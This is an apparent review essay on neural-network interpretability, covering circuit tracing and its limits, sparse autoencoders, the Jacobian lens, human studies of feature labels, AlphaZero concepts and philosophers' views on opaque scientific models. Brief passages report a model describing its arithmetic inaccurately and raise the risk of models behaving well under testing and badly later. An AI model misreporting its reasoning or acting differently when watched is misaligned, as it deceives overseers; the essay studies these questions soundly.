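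Interventions on the sum mostly had the expected effects, but not in every detail. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have made it answer 92, but it answered 91. People who understand the graph can predict that the last digit will be wrong and that the answer will stay roughly the same size, but they can't always predict the exact answer.

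Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for the same conversation contained the two routes described above. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned a different method for doing them. A model's account of its own working can therefore be plausible and arithmetically correct without describing what happened inside it.

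### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't claim the estimate is precise, and it could differ with other prompts or a stricter standard for insight. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Reconstruction error is part of the trouble. With 30 million features, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had an average error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best transcoder on the small model. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which influence other parts of the graph but have no labels and no causes that the graph can show. In one test, a user wrote a request for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled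 words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

The method also doesn't explain the model's attention. It copies the original model's attention pattern, so its graphs show which information moved but not why. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by picking option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model picked B because it had marked B as the correct answer, but not how it had identified B as correct. The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a model may give an answer because something has switched off the feature that would have prevented it.

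Features can also be at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. Different features covered different uses of the word, a problem known as feature splitting, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L that doesn't respond to "lion" because a feature for "lion" is already active. The label "starts with L" then looks right in nearly every example but has an exception that people would be unlikely to guess. Sparse methods run this risk because they penalize active features, and in the French contract example, one specific feature was penalized less than two general ones.

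The interventions also have limits. One layer after a change, its effects in the corrected copy and in the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method of making changes guarantees some of the agreement in earlier layers. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's actual output, and by that standard the Sacramento result is good evidence.

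Researchers outside Anthropic have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, describes replications and extensions by a group that included people from EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Sparse autoencoders have done less well in practical use. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving them lower priority after disappointing results. For example, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

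That result matters most for tasks where people already know what they are looking for. If they have examples of harmful and harmless requests, they can train a probe on them and don't need a list of thousands of other features. An autoencoder might still point to something nobody had thought to look for, but then there is no simple baseline to compare it with, and it is harder to tell whether it has succeeded.

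### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that describes an activation with a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

Suppose researchers increase one activation by 0.1, and the score for the word "France" a few words later rises by 0.02 in one text and 0.04 in another. The average rise is 0.03, or 0.3 per unit of activation. The method calculates such effects for all the activations in a layer at once and averages them over later positions in a thousand texts. Averaging helps separate a general tendency to mention France from the influence of each text's subject. This produces a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a layer's activations, h, the researchers multiply them by J and convert the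 result into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

Only a few of these words are strongly active at once. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. During the count, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words about thought and consciousness. When given code with a bug, the model detected the bug while still processing the code.

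The study compares this set of representations with the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, most of the brain's work goes on in separate processes, and a small amount of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for five matching properties in the model:

- it can report the contents in words;
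- it can bring them up or hold them on request;
- it uses them in reasoning;
- it can use the same contents for many different tasks;
- they make up only a small part of what it is processing.

The lens picks out representations by the first property alone, so they might not have had the other four. For example, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, once "France" is active in the workspace, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning.

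They also predicted that if the model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation should change its behaviour in another where it never says it. To test this, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted. Removing the new representations from the workspace undid most of the improvement, which is stronger evidence that the model reasons with them than a list of suggestive words would be.

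The comparison with the brain is imperfect because information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, while a transformer passes it forward through the layers once for each word. Gurnee and colleagues make no claim about whether the model has experiences. The lens is limited mostly to ideas that one word or fragment can express, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the study was still changing, partly in response, so their view is informed but not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so others can at least try the method without access to Claude.

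### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words such as "France" and "capital" can be interpreted in several ways. The model might be about to name the capital of France, or it might have detected that someone else got it wrong. Barez and colleagues survey two methods that try to produce whole sentences instead, Patchscopes and LatentQA.

Patchscopes uses a language model to explain its own activations. Researchers copy an activation from one text into a blank position in a second prompt, written to draw out a description. The second prompt might show several words, each repeated once, and then the blank. If the model fills in "Paris", the activation probably carried information about Paris. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations, such as what instructions the model that produced them received, using cases where researchers already know the answers.

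Language models' descriptions of activations may sound convincing because the models write well. If an activation comes from a text about the Eiffel Tower, a model can infer from only a hint of the subject that the text concerns Paris. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues found that such methods could do well on existing tests without any access to the activations. Some descriptions reflected the describing model's own knowledge and gave little information about the model under study.

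A better test uses information that isn't in the text. Suppose researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. One describing model receives the activations, and another receives only the hints. If the first names the word much more often, it has read information from the activations. The researchers can then change the activations so that the hints point to a different word, and check whether the description changes too.

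A description that passes could still be incomplete. It might correctly report that the model is adding two numbers but omit that it uses two routes to do so. Asking for more detail is risky, because the describing model was trained on many accounts of carrying the 1 and could produce one for any sum, even if the model it describes didn't add that way.

### Whether to explain from the bottom up

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think much of this work should start from a network's large-scale patterns instead of its individual parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that large networks are complex systems, in which enormous numbers of weak interactions produce patterns that the parts do not show individually. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

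Their more specific argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If so short a description captured what the model does, they say, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation is also likely to leave out rare exceptions, which are often where a system becomes dangerous.

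Critics say interpretability research has a poor record. A 2020 study found that some maps meant to show which parts of an image matter to a network barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2021, researchers found a neat pattern in the sentences that activated a unit in a language model, but it vanished when they used a different collection of text. A 2023 study of a model with 70 billion weights took months to find a group of units involved in one task, and those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

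Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, a top-down approach in which researchers look for patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

The compression argument is a good reason to doubt that one paragraph could explain everything a model does. It is weaker when the question is narrow, such as why the model said "Austin", because the answer doesn't have to cover the rest of the network. People also use explanations that are too long to hold in mind. A surgeon can't recall all of human anatomy at once, but she can look up the part she needs.

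The argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Circuit tracing failed on the scrambled request for malicious software, the kind of unusual input that matters for safety. But top-down methods can also fail on such inputs. A pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations might track something else in a strange one, and nobody would know without testing it there. Tests that Korznikov and colleagues published after the article add support for its doubts about sparse autoencoders. The Jacobian lens is harder to classify, because it identifies internal representations by their average effect on the whole model's output, without requiring anyone to trace a circuit first.

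Barez and colleagues distinguish two aims that critics of the field sometimes confuse. In what they call ambitious interpretability, researchers seek a complete account of a network's mechanisms. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers look for whatever helps with a particular safety task and measure progress on a smaller proxy task.

The best reason to want a complete account of a model is that the model might behave well whenever people test it and badly later. Barez and colleagues say that the usual safety training and testing are not robust against this kind of deception. A partial account might leave out the mechanism that causes it, and they list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the field's risks. Partial work has the advantage that people can tell when it fails. Google DeepMind's researchers compared an autoencoder with a simple baseline on one task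 and found that the baseline did better. No one has a comparable test of whether an account of an entire language model is complete.

How complete an explanation must be depends on the claim it supports. The Dallas graph was enough to predict that replacing Texas with California would make the model answer "Sacramento", even though much of the model remained unexplained. It could not show that the model would never give a particular answer, because the cause of that answer might lie in the error nodes.

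## Experiments on whether people understand what is found inside networks

Language models write and score most of the labels for language-model features, so a good score doesn't directly show that a person can use the label. Researchers can test this by asking people to make predictions and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had less help. Most of these experiments have used image networks, and one unusual study tested chess grandmasters.

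### Guessing which picture activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict activations in the middle layers of GoogLeNet, an early image network. Each trial used one feature map, a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in a picture. Participants saw some reference pictures that activated the feature map very strongly and some that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly.

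The researchers mainly wanted to test synthetic pictures, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until a unit's activation is as high as possible. Many others had used such pictures to label units. The first experiment had ten participants and compared synthetic pictures with ordinary photographs. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference pictures and 92% of the time with photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without reference pictures, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

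Scores on a two-way choice overstate how often people recognise the right picture, because random guesses are right half the time. If people guess at random whenever they don't recognise the picture, a score of 92% means that they recognised it 84% of the time, and a score of 82% means 64%.

A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and people who knew little about neural networks. When participants saw only one reference picture, they scored about 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic picture. Feature maps that looked especially clear to researchers were only slightly easier than ones chosen at random. The groups were small, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed.

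Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right picture, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. People can evidently predict what a unit will do without being able to say what it stands for. The task was also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation and the researchers had designed the experiment to get the best possible performance.

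### Are larger or newer networks easier to read?

There was some reason to hope that units would be easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. A larger network has more units and so less need for superposition, which might leave each unit with a clearer meaning. Some networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by giving the same task to more than 1,900 online workers. It compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, some trained on about a million pictures and some on 400 million. At least 63 people who passed quality checks worked on each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

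People scored about 80% on all nine networks when they had photographs as references. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the two newest designs seemed slightly harder. More accurate networks were no easier to interpret with photographs, and may have been harder with synthetic pictures. Training a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input made synthetic pictures more helpful, but photographs still worked better.

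Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most strongly activating photograph with one from around the 99th percentile, so only about 1% of pictures would activate the unit more strongly. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic references they fell almost to the level of guessing. People had apparently learned only how the unit behaves at its extreme. The units they read best in the easier task were not always the ones they read best in the harder one.

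This is the more damaging result, because a network's behaviour on ordinary pictures depends on ordinary activations, and a label that fits only the top few pictures does not describe those activations.

An important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they tested only single units. If networks store features as directions across many units, people were studying the wrong parts. The researchers also could not test the vision network with 22 billion weights that Dehghani and colleagues described in the same year, because its weights were not public, but they doubted that it would have changed their conclusion. The results are still evidence against the hope that size alone will make units readable, but they provide little evidence about features that researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder.

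### Predicting what a network will answer

Predicting a whole network's answer is closer to what de Regt and Dieks mean by intelligibility. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 online workers and measured whether explanations helped them predict a network's answers. The explanations were maps highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the network, so they described the input rather than the hidden units.

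Each participant studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. While studying, some also saw highlight maps made by one of six methods. Others saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network. Nobody saw a map during the tests, because it could have revealed the answer.

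The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to predict its mistakes as well as its successes. These are the average scores over the three tests for three of the six methods:

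| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Answers and control maps | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Answers and Grad-CAM maps | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Answers and Saliency maps | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Answers and SmoothGrad maps | 74% | 85% | 56% |

Some maps clearly helped with the first two tasks. Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies. Saliency helped little with the huskies but did well on the leaves. None of the six methods significantly helped with the foxes.

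Colin and colleagues investigated why the maps sometimes failed to help people. Engineers often judge a map by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence falls, but a method's score on this test didn't predict whether it helped people. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure either. The researchers think the maps show which part of an image matters but not what about that part matters. Someone who learns that the network is using a fox's ears still doesn't know whether it is responding to their length, colour or shape. With huskies, knowing that the network relies on the snow is nearly the whole explanation.

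That account fits the scores and the example, though with only three tasks it is hard to rule out other explanations. The study's design is probably its most useful contribution. Without the group that studied only the network's answers, the 83% score on the leaves would look like strong evidence that the maps help, but people got most of the way to that score just by seeing the answers.

### Labels that change with the text

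Readers can agree on a label and still be wrong about it. The fullest demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed sentences from several collections to BERT, an older language model, and looked at the ones that activated a given unit most.

In a collection taken from a question website, the sentences that activated unit 221 in the last layer most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, while those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Anyone who used only one collection would have given the unit a neat label, but the label would have depended on the collection.

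To see how common this was, two people read sets of ten sentences and marked any pattern they found. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

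The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences seldom had them. But a randomly chosen direction looked as meaningful as a single unit, and the annotated units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Geography offers an analogy for how a label can fit one collection of text but not another. The northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, while those in France are near the sea. Neighboring towns tend to have something in common, so someone who had seen only the Italian towns might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT also places similar sentences near each other, and that each collection of sentences occupies its own region. They also found some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common, so not every pattern is an illusion. They recommend testing a label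 on several collections.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature whose machine-written label was about physical actions involving force or effort. The feature's strongest examples instead suggested verbs that take a part of the body as their subject or object. The two readings would lead people to different predictions for a sentence about pushing a car. Only one reader inspected this one feature, so the example doesn't show how often such labels are wrong.

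Few experiments seem to have tested people in this way on the features and circuits of recent language models, though some may have gone unnoticed. Cost is a likely reason. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. At that price per unit, testing the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost over $100 million. Testing a random sample of a few hundred features would be affordable, and would be enough to check whether people can use the labels that language models rate highly.

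Testing whether people understand a circuit would need a different task. Participants could, for instance, study the graph for the Dallas prompt and predict what the model will answer after researchers suppress a group of features. A comparison group would see only the prompt and some of the model's ordinary answers. Researchers who make such graphs already predict the effects of their interventions, but they have also spent a long time with the model, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from the graph.

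### Human concepts in a chess program

In all these experiments, people were trying to recognise things they already had words for, such as snow or songs. Researchers can use chess to study concepts that people may not have, because programs now play far better than any person and there are human experts to consult.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for a broad range of human chess concepts in its network. For example, researchers can train a probe on each layer's activations, at many stages of AlphaZero's training, to distinguish positions with both bishops from positions without. The probes that succeed show where in the network the information is available and when it became available.

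McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had acquired human chess knowledge without being taught any. They also studied how its choice of opening moves developed, with comments from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They worried that if a strong network's representations had nothing in common with human concepts, people might be unable to follow even a perfectly accurate explanation of its moves.

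The finding reduces that worry but doesn't remove it. A probe can only find concepts that the researchers thought of, so it can't show how much of what the network has learned lies outside their list, or whether the network uses the concepts on it. The study also didn't require anyone to learn anything or make a prediction that the researchers scored.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have and then teach them to people. They began with positions in which AlphaZero had chosen one line of play over another, and looked for a direction in the activations that scored higher along the chosen line. For example, if two units have activations of 3 and 1 on the chosen line, and 1 and 1 on the rejected one, a direction that uses only the first unit separates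 the two lines. A real search covers many positions and far more units, and favours directions that use as few units as possible.

Most directions found in this way are of no use to a chess player, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples. They then chose positions to illustrate each remaining concept, without naming or describing it.

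Four leading grandmasters took part. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles. Then they studied examples together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The 2023 version of the study gives these scores:

| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
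| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 46%. The published version is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Few experiments provide evidence this strong that people can learn something from a network's internal representations. The participants were also lifelong experts, who had the least left to learn.

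The experiment was also very small. Each test had only about a dozen puzzles, so the fourth player's improvement amounts to about one more correct answer. No comparison group took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions, so scores may have risen because the second set of puzzles was a little easier or because the players got used to the format. The players may also have learned that the answer was usually a move that looked odd to them, which alone could raise a score even if they hadn't understood a particular concept.

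A better design would give some players the same number of AlphaZero's solutions, taken from positions unrelated to the concepts. If these players improved as much as those taught the concepts, the concepts would have added nothing. Colin and colleagues used their control maps for a similar purpose. Grandmasters are harder to recruit than online workers, but strong club players might be suitable.

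Schut and colleagues also filtered the concepts, keeping only those that another network could learn from examples. That makes sense for teaching, but it means the result can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Like Borowski's participants, who picked the right photograph for reasons nobody could state, a grandmaster who finds the right move doesn't necessarily have the concept in a form she could explain to a colleague.

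### Concepts that people may lack

The philosophers Humphreys and Alvarado raised the possibility that some of a network's representations will stay unknowable to people. In Ratti's reconstruction of the argument from Humphreys's later work, scientists who use a computer normally translate what it does into the terms of their own field, so that they can check it by their own standards. But a deep network spreads each representation over many units, and people have to infer what it refers to. If the translation fails, the machine in effect has its own point of view on the subject, which may displace the human one.

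Humphreys mentions both patterns that people are not accustomed to and patterns that they are unable to interpret, which need separate treatment. A grandmaster who improves after studying a few positions was unaccustomed to a pattern but able to learn it. Spreading a representation over many units doesn't permanently prevent people from interpreting it either, since researchers recovered the waves in networks that do clock addition. Neither a run of failed attempts nor a few successes chosen because they were teachable can establish whether a network is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense.

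Ratti rejects Humphreys's pessimism on other grounds. He thinks Humphreys neglects the many parts of the work that scientists control besides the representations. With the flood network, hydrologists choose the rain gauges and the test data, and decide how much error to accept. That is a good answer to the charge that people have lost control of the science, but it doesn't explain what the network has learned about rivers.

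*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a view at the other end of the debate, which it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, that is, to do well on new inputs by exploiting regularities in the data. It doesn't cover cases where a network memorises answers or relies on a jumble of faulty rules of thumb, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept can also happen.

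Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case draws on a link between understanding and compression. Anyone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting point can work out its position at any later time without storing a list of positions. Random noise has no such short description, and there is nothing in it to understand. A network that generalises must have picked up some of the structure in its data, so there should be something in it to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a network's internal computations as an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract.

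This makes it plausible that a short account exists, but people also have to be able to follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a compressed computer file isn't easier to understand than the original. The short proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote for small networks had the same weakness. A compact account of a network might rest on a few concepts that take years to learn, or that no one can learn.

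The paper also argues that research into networks' mechanisms can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. That may be right for the complete account that some researchers want, but it seems too strong for more modest aims, such as explaining why a model answered "Austin". Even if the research does depend on the conjecture, that isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed that people invent new words for a network's concepts, precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. They think that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words will describe the network's concepts badly. Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies, in which the grandmasters had no words for the concepts.

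In a first test of the proposal, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to respond to them. One word controlled the length of its answers and another made the answers more varied. This shows that a new word can be a convenient way to control a model's behaviour. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so only the model had to learn something. The proposal also calls for people to learn words for things in the network that they had no concept of, which is harder.

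A name might help with that, since it lets people discuss examples and correct each other. It could also mislead them by making a vague pattern seem definite, and unit 221 shows how easily that can happen. Researchers could test this with chess players. One group would study positions labeled with the concept's name, a second the same positions without the name, and a third unrelated positions. All three would then sort new positions by whether the concept applies, which would measure their grasp of it more directly than asking them to guess AlphaZero's next move.

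## What scientists have learned about the world from opaque networks

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions wanted to get better at chess, and they could do that without understanding AlphaZero. Scientists are often in the same position. A doctor who uses a network to predict diabetes may want to understand diabetes and have very little interest in networks. Understanding a network is different from using it to understand what it models, and philosophers disagree about how much scientists need to understand the network to use it this way.

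### Missing evidence or a black box?

Sullivan argues that opacity matters less than what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its target. People rarely need to know how a model carries out its calculations. A program can work out 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product (4, 12, 24), or by putting off the multiplications until it reaches 1 and then working back up. A climate scientist whose model needs the answer doesn't have to know which method the program uses.

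The same is true of Schelling's model of segregation, which people can run in any programming language. At first it suggested only a possible cause of segregation. Tests in the early 1990s gave limited evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they live. The model could then help explain real segregation, though nobody had learned anything new about how the model itself worked.

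Sullivan accepts that people can learn little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, but she thinks the users of deep networks know more than that. They know how they trained the network, and they can use highlight maps to detect when it relies on snow to recognise wolves.

She then compares three networks she considers equally opaque. Deep Patient, from 2016, predicts diseases from medical records. Its makers trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 conditions. It did better than its rivals overall but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The makers suspected that doctors test for diabetes at so many routine check-ups that having had a test does little to distinguish one patient from another. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions rather than the diseases themselves.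 Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient shows that records can predict disease and suggests correlations to investigate, but does not yet explain why people fall ill.

Her second example is the network that classifies skin lesions. Doctors already know a lot about what melanomas look like, which is good evidence that the network's input is relevant to the disease. She therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand why they should remove a particular mole for testing, at least for patients with white skin, who provided most of the training pictures.

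The third network, from 2018, predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. It could tell which of two people, one gay and one straight, was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women, using five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people posed, which prenatal hormones don't explain, so the link between the model and the supposed cause is very weak.

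Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan attributes the differences in what people can learn from them to the linking evidence.

### Räz and Beisbart's reply

The philosophers Räz and Beisbart replied in 2022 that these examples show that linking evidence matters, but don't show that opacity is irrelevant. Three plants in the same poor soil may grow to different heights because they get different amounts of water, yet all three might have grown taller in better soil. Similarly, opacity may limit what scientists learn from all of these networks, even if linking evidence explains why they learn more from some than from others.

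They also reject the comparison with multiplication. A short rule gives the right product for any two numbers, so people know what a multiplication program should compute even if they don't know how it does so. There is no such rule for identifying handwritten digits. About 10²³⁶ black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels are possible, and people can label only a tiny fraction of them. They rely on examples to know what the network should do, and what it actually does is too complicated for them to state.

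Räz and Beisbart also think that no one fully understands why networks do well on new data. In a 2017 experiment, researchers shuffled the labels on training pictures, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "lorry". The networks learned the shuffled labels, though this didn't help them classify new pictures. Networks can evidently memorise a whole training set, so it is puzzling that they find general patterns when the labels are correct. Räz and Beisbart think that without an explanation, people can't rule out that a network succeeds for the wrong reasons, like the model that linked asthma with surviving pneumonia.

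If a hospital always gives asthma patients extra care, its new records will continue to link asthma with survival. A network could be provably accurate on those records and still mislead anyone who wanted to know what asthma does to the lungs. It therefore seems optimistic to hope that mathematical guarantees of accuracy on new data would make such mistakes unlikely.

Their most persuasive point is that the evidence linking a model to what it represents overlaps with knowledge of the network. To tell whether Deep Patient tracks diabetes or doctors' habits, researchers have to know which parts of the records it uses, and that is a fact about the network. Sullivan's own example therefore suggests that opacity can be one cause of link uncertainty.

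Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can improve people's grasp of how things in a field are connected, such as which symptoms tend to occur together, but they deny that this amounts to knowing why something happened.

### What it would take to explain a thunderstorm

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, set out in 2025 what knowing why something happened requires. He drew on several theories of explanation and tried not to depend on any one of them. His five conditions are roughly these:

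- There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out whatever is irrelevant.
- The explanation is true, or at least fits the evidence in the main respects.
- The person accepts it.
- The person can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.
- The person has good reasons for accepting it.

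He applies them to networks that forecast the weather. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to predict four quantities, including the temperature near the ground, across the whole globe. The networks received earlier values of the same quantities and some information about terrain and sunlight. Their designers built in almost no meteorology. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have done better than conventional models.

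Suppose a network correctly forecasts a thunderstorm. The forecast can be written as an argument: the air was in a certain state, the network correctly predicts later states from such states, and so a storm will form. The network behind the second premise may have encoded a law of nature or a description of rising air, or it may have encoded only correlations. A scientist who has only trained and run the network can't tell which, so the first condition is already a problem.

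The other conditions depend on having the explanation. The scientist can accept that the network contains an explanation, just as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address themselves. The network's record of good forecasts gives her some reason to accept this, but she still can't reason with an explanation she doesn't have. She could make the air drier in the input and run the network again, but Beisbart says that the reasoning would then be shared between her and the computer.

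That last step may be too strict, since meteorologists also rerun simulations that they can't follow in their heads. For Beisbart, the difference is that programmers put the equations of fluid motion into a conventional simulation, so people know that it contains laws, however long the calculation. For the same reason, he thinks the problem differs slightly from Sullivan's. Even if there is excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the weather, it could be unclear whether the network contains an explanation.

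Beisbart limits this argument to a person who runs a network once and reads off the answer. People can learn more by comparing runs. In 2020 Knüsel and Baumberger used a model made of many decision trees to reproduce changes in the Earth's surface temperature. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences on the climate. This comparison supports the claim that human activity causes at least some of the warming, and someone could make the same comparison with a network.

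Such comparisons work only if the model includes everything relevant that might change along with the chosen input. A network trained on barometer readings would forecast a storm if someone entered a lower reading, but pushing down a real barometer's needle doesn't cause storms. To rule out such mistakes, researchers already need to know a good deal about the causes.

### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians have used a neural network to find a new result about knots. They describe a knot, a closed loop in space, by quantities that stay the same however they bend the loop, as long as they don't cut it. Some of these quantities are geometric and others are algebraic. Mathematicians had suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

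In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, well above chance. They then measured how strongly small changes in each input affected the network's error. Three inputs had the strongest effect: the longitudinal translation, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ.

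The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ is 8 and μ is 1 + i, for example, λ/μ is 4 − 4i and the slope is 4. They guessed that the slope was close to twice the signature, so that this knot's signature should be about 2. Their first precise version of the guess failed for some specially constructed knots. They revised it and proved that

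|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³,

where c is a fixed number, the volume is another geometric quantity, and r is small if the space around the knot has a very narrow part.

The mathematicians learned from the network only which inputs mattered. They already knew what every input meant, and they didn't have to interpret any hidden units. They did the rest of the work themselves, and their proof would be valid even if the network had been right by accident.

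The case doesn't settle the dispute between Sullivan and her critics. An opaque network helped people understand knots, as she would expect. But that understanding comes from the theorem and its proof, which people can follow line by line, so Räz and Beisbart can accept the result without changing their view.

### A law of gravity from the planets

According to Beisbart, Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on observations of the solar system, then used a program to search for a formula that matched some of the network's internal values. The program found Newton's law of gravitation.

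A formula search looks for a short equation that fits a list of numbers. If a network's value for the pull between two bodies is 36 at a distance of 1, 9 at a distance of 2 and 4 at a distance of 3, the equation "36 divided by the square of the distance" fits all three. The list could come from any part of a network, so researchers need a reason to search one part rather than another.

Lemos and colleagues had a very good reason, because they had designed the network around forces. Each connection between two bodies represented the force between them. They built in two of Newton's laws, that force equals mass times acceleration and that two bodies pull on each other equally hard. If the pull between bodies with masses of 1 and 3 is 6, the first must accelerate at 6 and the second at 2. The network still had to work out the masses and how the pull depends on mass and distance, with many bodies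 pulling on each other at once.

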